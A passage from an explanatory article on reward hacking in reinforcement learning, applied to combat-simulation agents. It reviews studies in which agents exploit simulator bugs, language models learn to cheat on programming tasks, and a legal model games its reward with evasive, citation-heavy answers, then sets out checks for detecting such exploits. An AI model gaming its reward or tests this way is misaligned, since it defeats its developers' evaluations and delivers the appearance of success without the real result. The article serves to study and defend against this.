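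Some proxies did no harm. In another version of the plane game, the agent earned reward for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also scored more points because they flew further. But a few agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran.

In such experiments, the researchers decide which reward is "true". Pan and colleagues trained the glucose agent to protect the patient's health and treated cost as the true objective, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse.

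### What later work has added

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Penalising unusual actions is less reliable, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. This table gives the true reward in three of their tasks, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
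|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, kept close to the base policy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

With the penalty, training improved results in all three tasks instead of making them much worse, though the improvement in the pandemic task was small. AlphaStar used a similar penalty for straying from human play. In air combat, such a penalty would also discourage useful new manoeuvres, because pilots rarely fly them.

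Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the earlier method chose its settings by looking at the true reward, which designers usually can't do. They instead train against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This improved worst-case results and kept ordinary true reward competitive. But the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in situations that the base policy never reaches, and their worst-case scores exclude runs that entered such situations, which is where an unfamiliar exploit would be.

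The base policy must also be free of exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that a language model learned to cheat when 1% of its training examples contained cheating, and that reinforcement learning then made it cheat more. A combat agent that starts by imitating recorded fights could learn a simulator exploit in the same way.

Most other recent evidence also comes from language models, and it confirms that a proxy score can keep rising while performance on the true objective falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward measured surface features and did not penalise a failure to answer. The model learned to write long, citation-filled replies that gave no definite answer, much like a fighter that tracks its target and never fires. It may have kept its legal ability, since it did no worse on the few questions it answered.

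*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives some support to the sudden transitions that Pan and colleagues reported, as it found a model-size threshold for reward hacking in its environment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the onset of hacking varied widely and that two of its settings produced none.

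Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know the turning point in advance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, but the proof does not show where that point is. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate it beforehand and should therefore limit optimisation.

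In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did predict when cheating would set in, though in a narrower setting. They recorded 325 training runs in which language models could cheat on programming tasks, and defined the onset as the first step at which the model cheated on at least half of its attempts. How often a model cheated before training did not determine the onset, which also varied between runs of the same recipe. Their simulator, trained on ten runs of a small model, predicted the median onset for a larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. Using the simulator to choose the order of tasks nearly doubled the training time before the onset.

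This doesn't refute Maier and colleagues, because the method needs both a detector that recognises the exploit and earlier runs in which the exploit appeared. A combat AI team could use it for a known problem such as stalling, but not for an exploit nobody has seen. Deng and colleagues also found that ordering tasks from easy to hard made reward hacking worse. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of combat curricula, such as the one the AlphaDogfight organisers used.

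### Four checks for a combat simulation

Designers of combat agents can rarely calculate the angle between a proxy reward and the true reward, but they can look for signs that the proxy has stopped working. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers of language models to test with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts. Both tests have counterparts in air combat.

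Kills and losses are a natural held-out measure for a reward based on angles. They expose stalling, because kills fall while the reward rises. They would not have revealed Heron's near-collisions in the Trials, though, because they don't count near-collisions. Broad tests of ability can also miss damage. In the rubric experiments, models that had learned to hack did worse on the task they had trained for, but some barely declined on a general benchmark. It therefore helps to add measures that a suspected exploit would change, such as the closest approach or the delay between the first good shot and the first shot fired.

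Testing an agent against unfamiliar opponents can show whether it has learned the habits of its training partners. If it wins 90% of fights against those partners and 55% against new opponents, much of its apparent skill came from familiarity. The new opponents should differ in kind from the training partners, for example another team's agents, human pilots, or an agent trained specifically to beat the finished one. This test doesn't detect faults shared by every fight in the simulator, such as an unrealistic damage formula that an agent can exploit against any opponent.

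Plotting the reward against the win rate throughout training shows when they diverge, which a single test at the end cannot. Karwowski and colleagues measured this pattern, in which the reward rises while wins fall. Small tests can miss the decline, since a drop in win rate from 60% to 55% reaches two standard errors only with about 800 fights at each point. Designers also need several training runs, because the divergence starts at different points in different runs. The plot does not reveal exploits that produce wins, such as the StarCraft agents' trick of letting the built-in AI fight for them.

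Expert reviewers can catch that kind of exploit because they watch what the agent does. They should concentrate on the highest-scoring fights. Suppose an exploit appears in 5% of fights and always puts them in the top tenth by score. A random sample of 20 fights has a 64% chance of including it, while a random sample of 20 from the top tenth will almost certainly include it. Dharna and colleagues distinguish faulty rewards from faulty environments, so reviewers can look for both legal flying that no commander would want and events that real physics or the rules would prevent.

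Reviewers can miss a small physical error that looks normal on screen, and may mistake an unusual but valid manoeuvre for a fault. Automatic screening is a weak substitute so far. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### How held-out measures wear out

A measure stays held out only while nobody uses it to choose between agents. Suppose a team trains 50 agents that would each win half their fights in the long run, tests each one in 100 fights and keeps the one with the highest score. That agent will have scored about 61% through luck alone. Testing it in a new set of fights removes this error, and its score falls back to around 50%.

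New fights against the same opponents don't remove the other kind of error, because repeated selection favours agents that happen to suit the test, as with Ofria's evolving programs. This can happen even if none of the agents trained on the test.

Even a much better measure can fail when an agent optimizes it hard enough. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the "true" reward for their language model task, but they did not train an agent on it directly because they found that agents could hack it too. Wang and colleagues warn that when developers keep updating an evaluator and a model together, the two can end up with the same blind spots. A team developing combat AI that adds a penalty after every exploit it notices may be left with the exploits its tests cannot detect.

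The plot of reward against wins becomes less reliable with use in the same way. Keeping the version from the peak of the win curve is a form of early stopping and doesn't require an estimate of θ. But the peak is partly due to luck, so it overstates how good the agent is. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that early stopping limits how much an agent can gain but doesn't separate earned reward from hacked reward. The version at the peak may already contain an exploit that hasn't yet reduced its wins.

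A team can keep its evaluations reliable for longer by holding two sets of opponents and measures out of training. It uses the first set to choose between agents and the second only once, for the final result. Reporting how many agents it compared helps readers judge how much luck may have contributed to that result. Once the second set has influenced a decision, its opponents can join the training pool, and the team needs new ones for the next final test.

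Expert judgement needs the same protection. Lockheed Martin's engineers adjusted a reward until the flying looked right to a few reviewers. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but each round also selects for flying those reviewers approve of. Pilots who had seen none of the earlier versions would judge the final one more independently.
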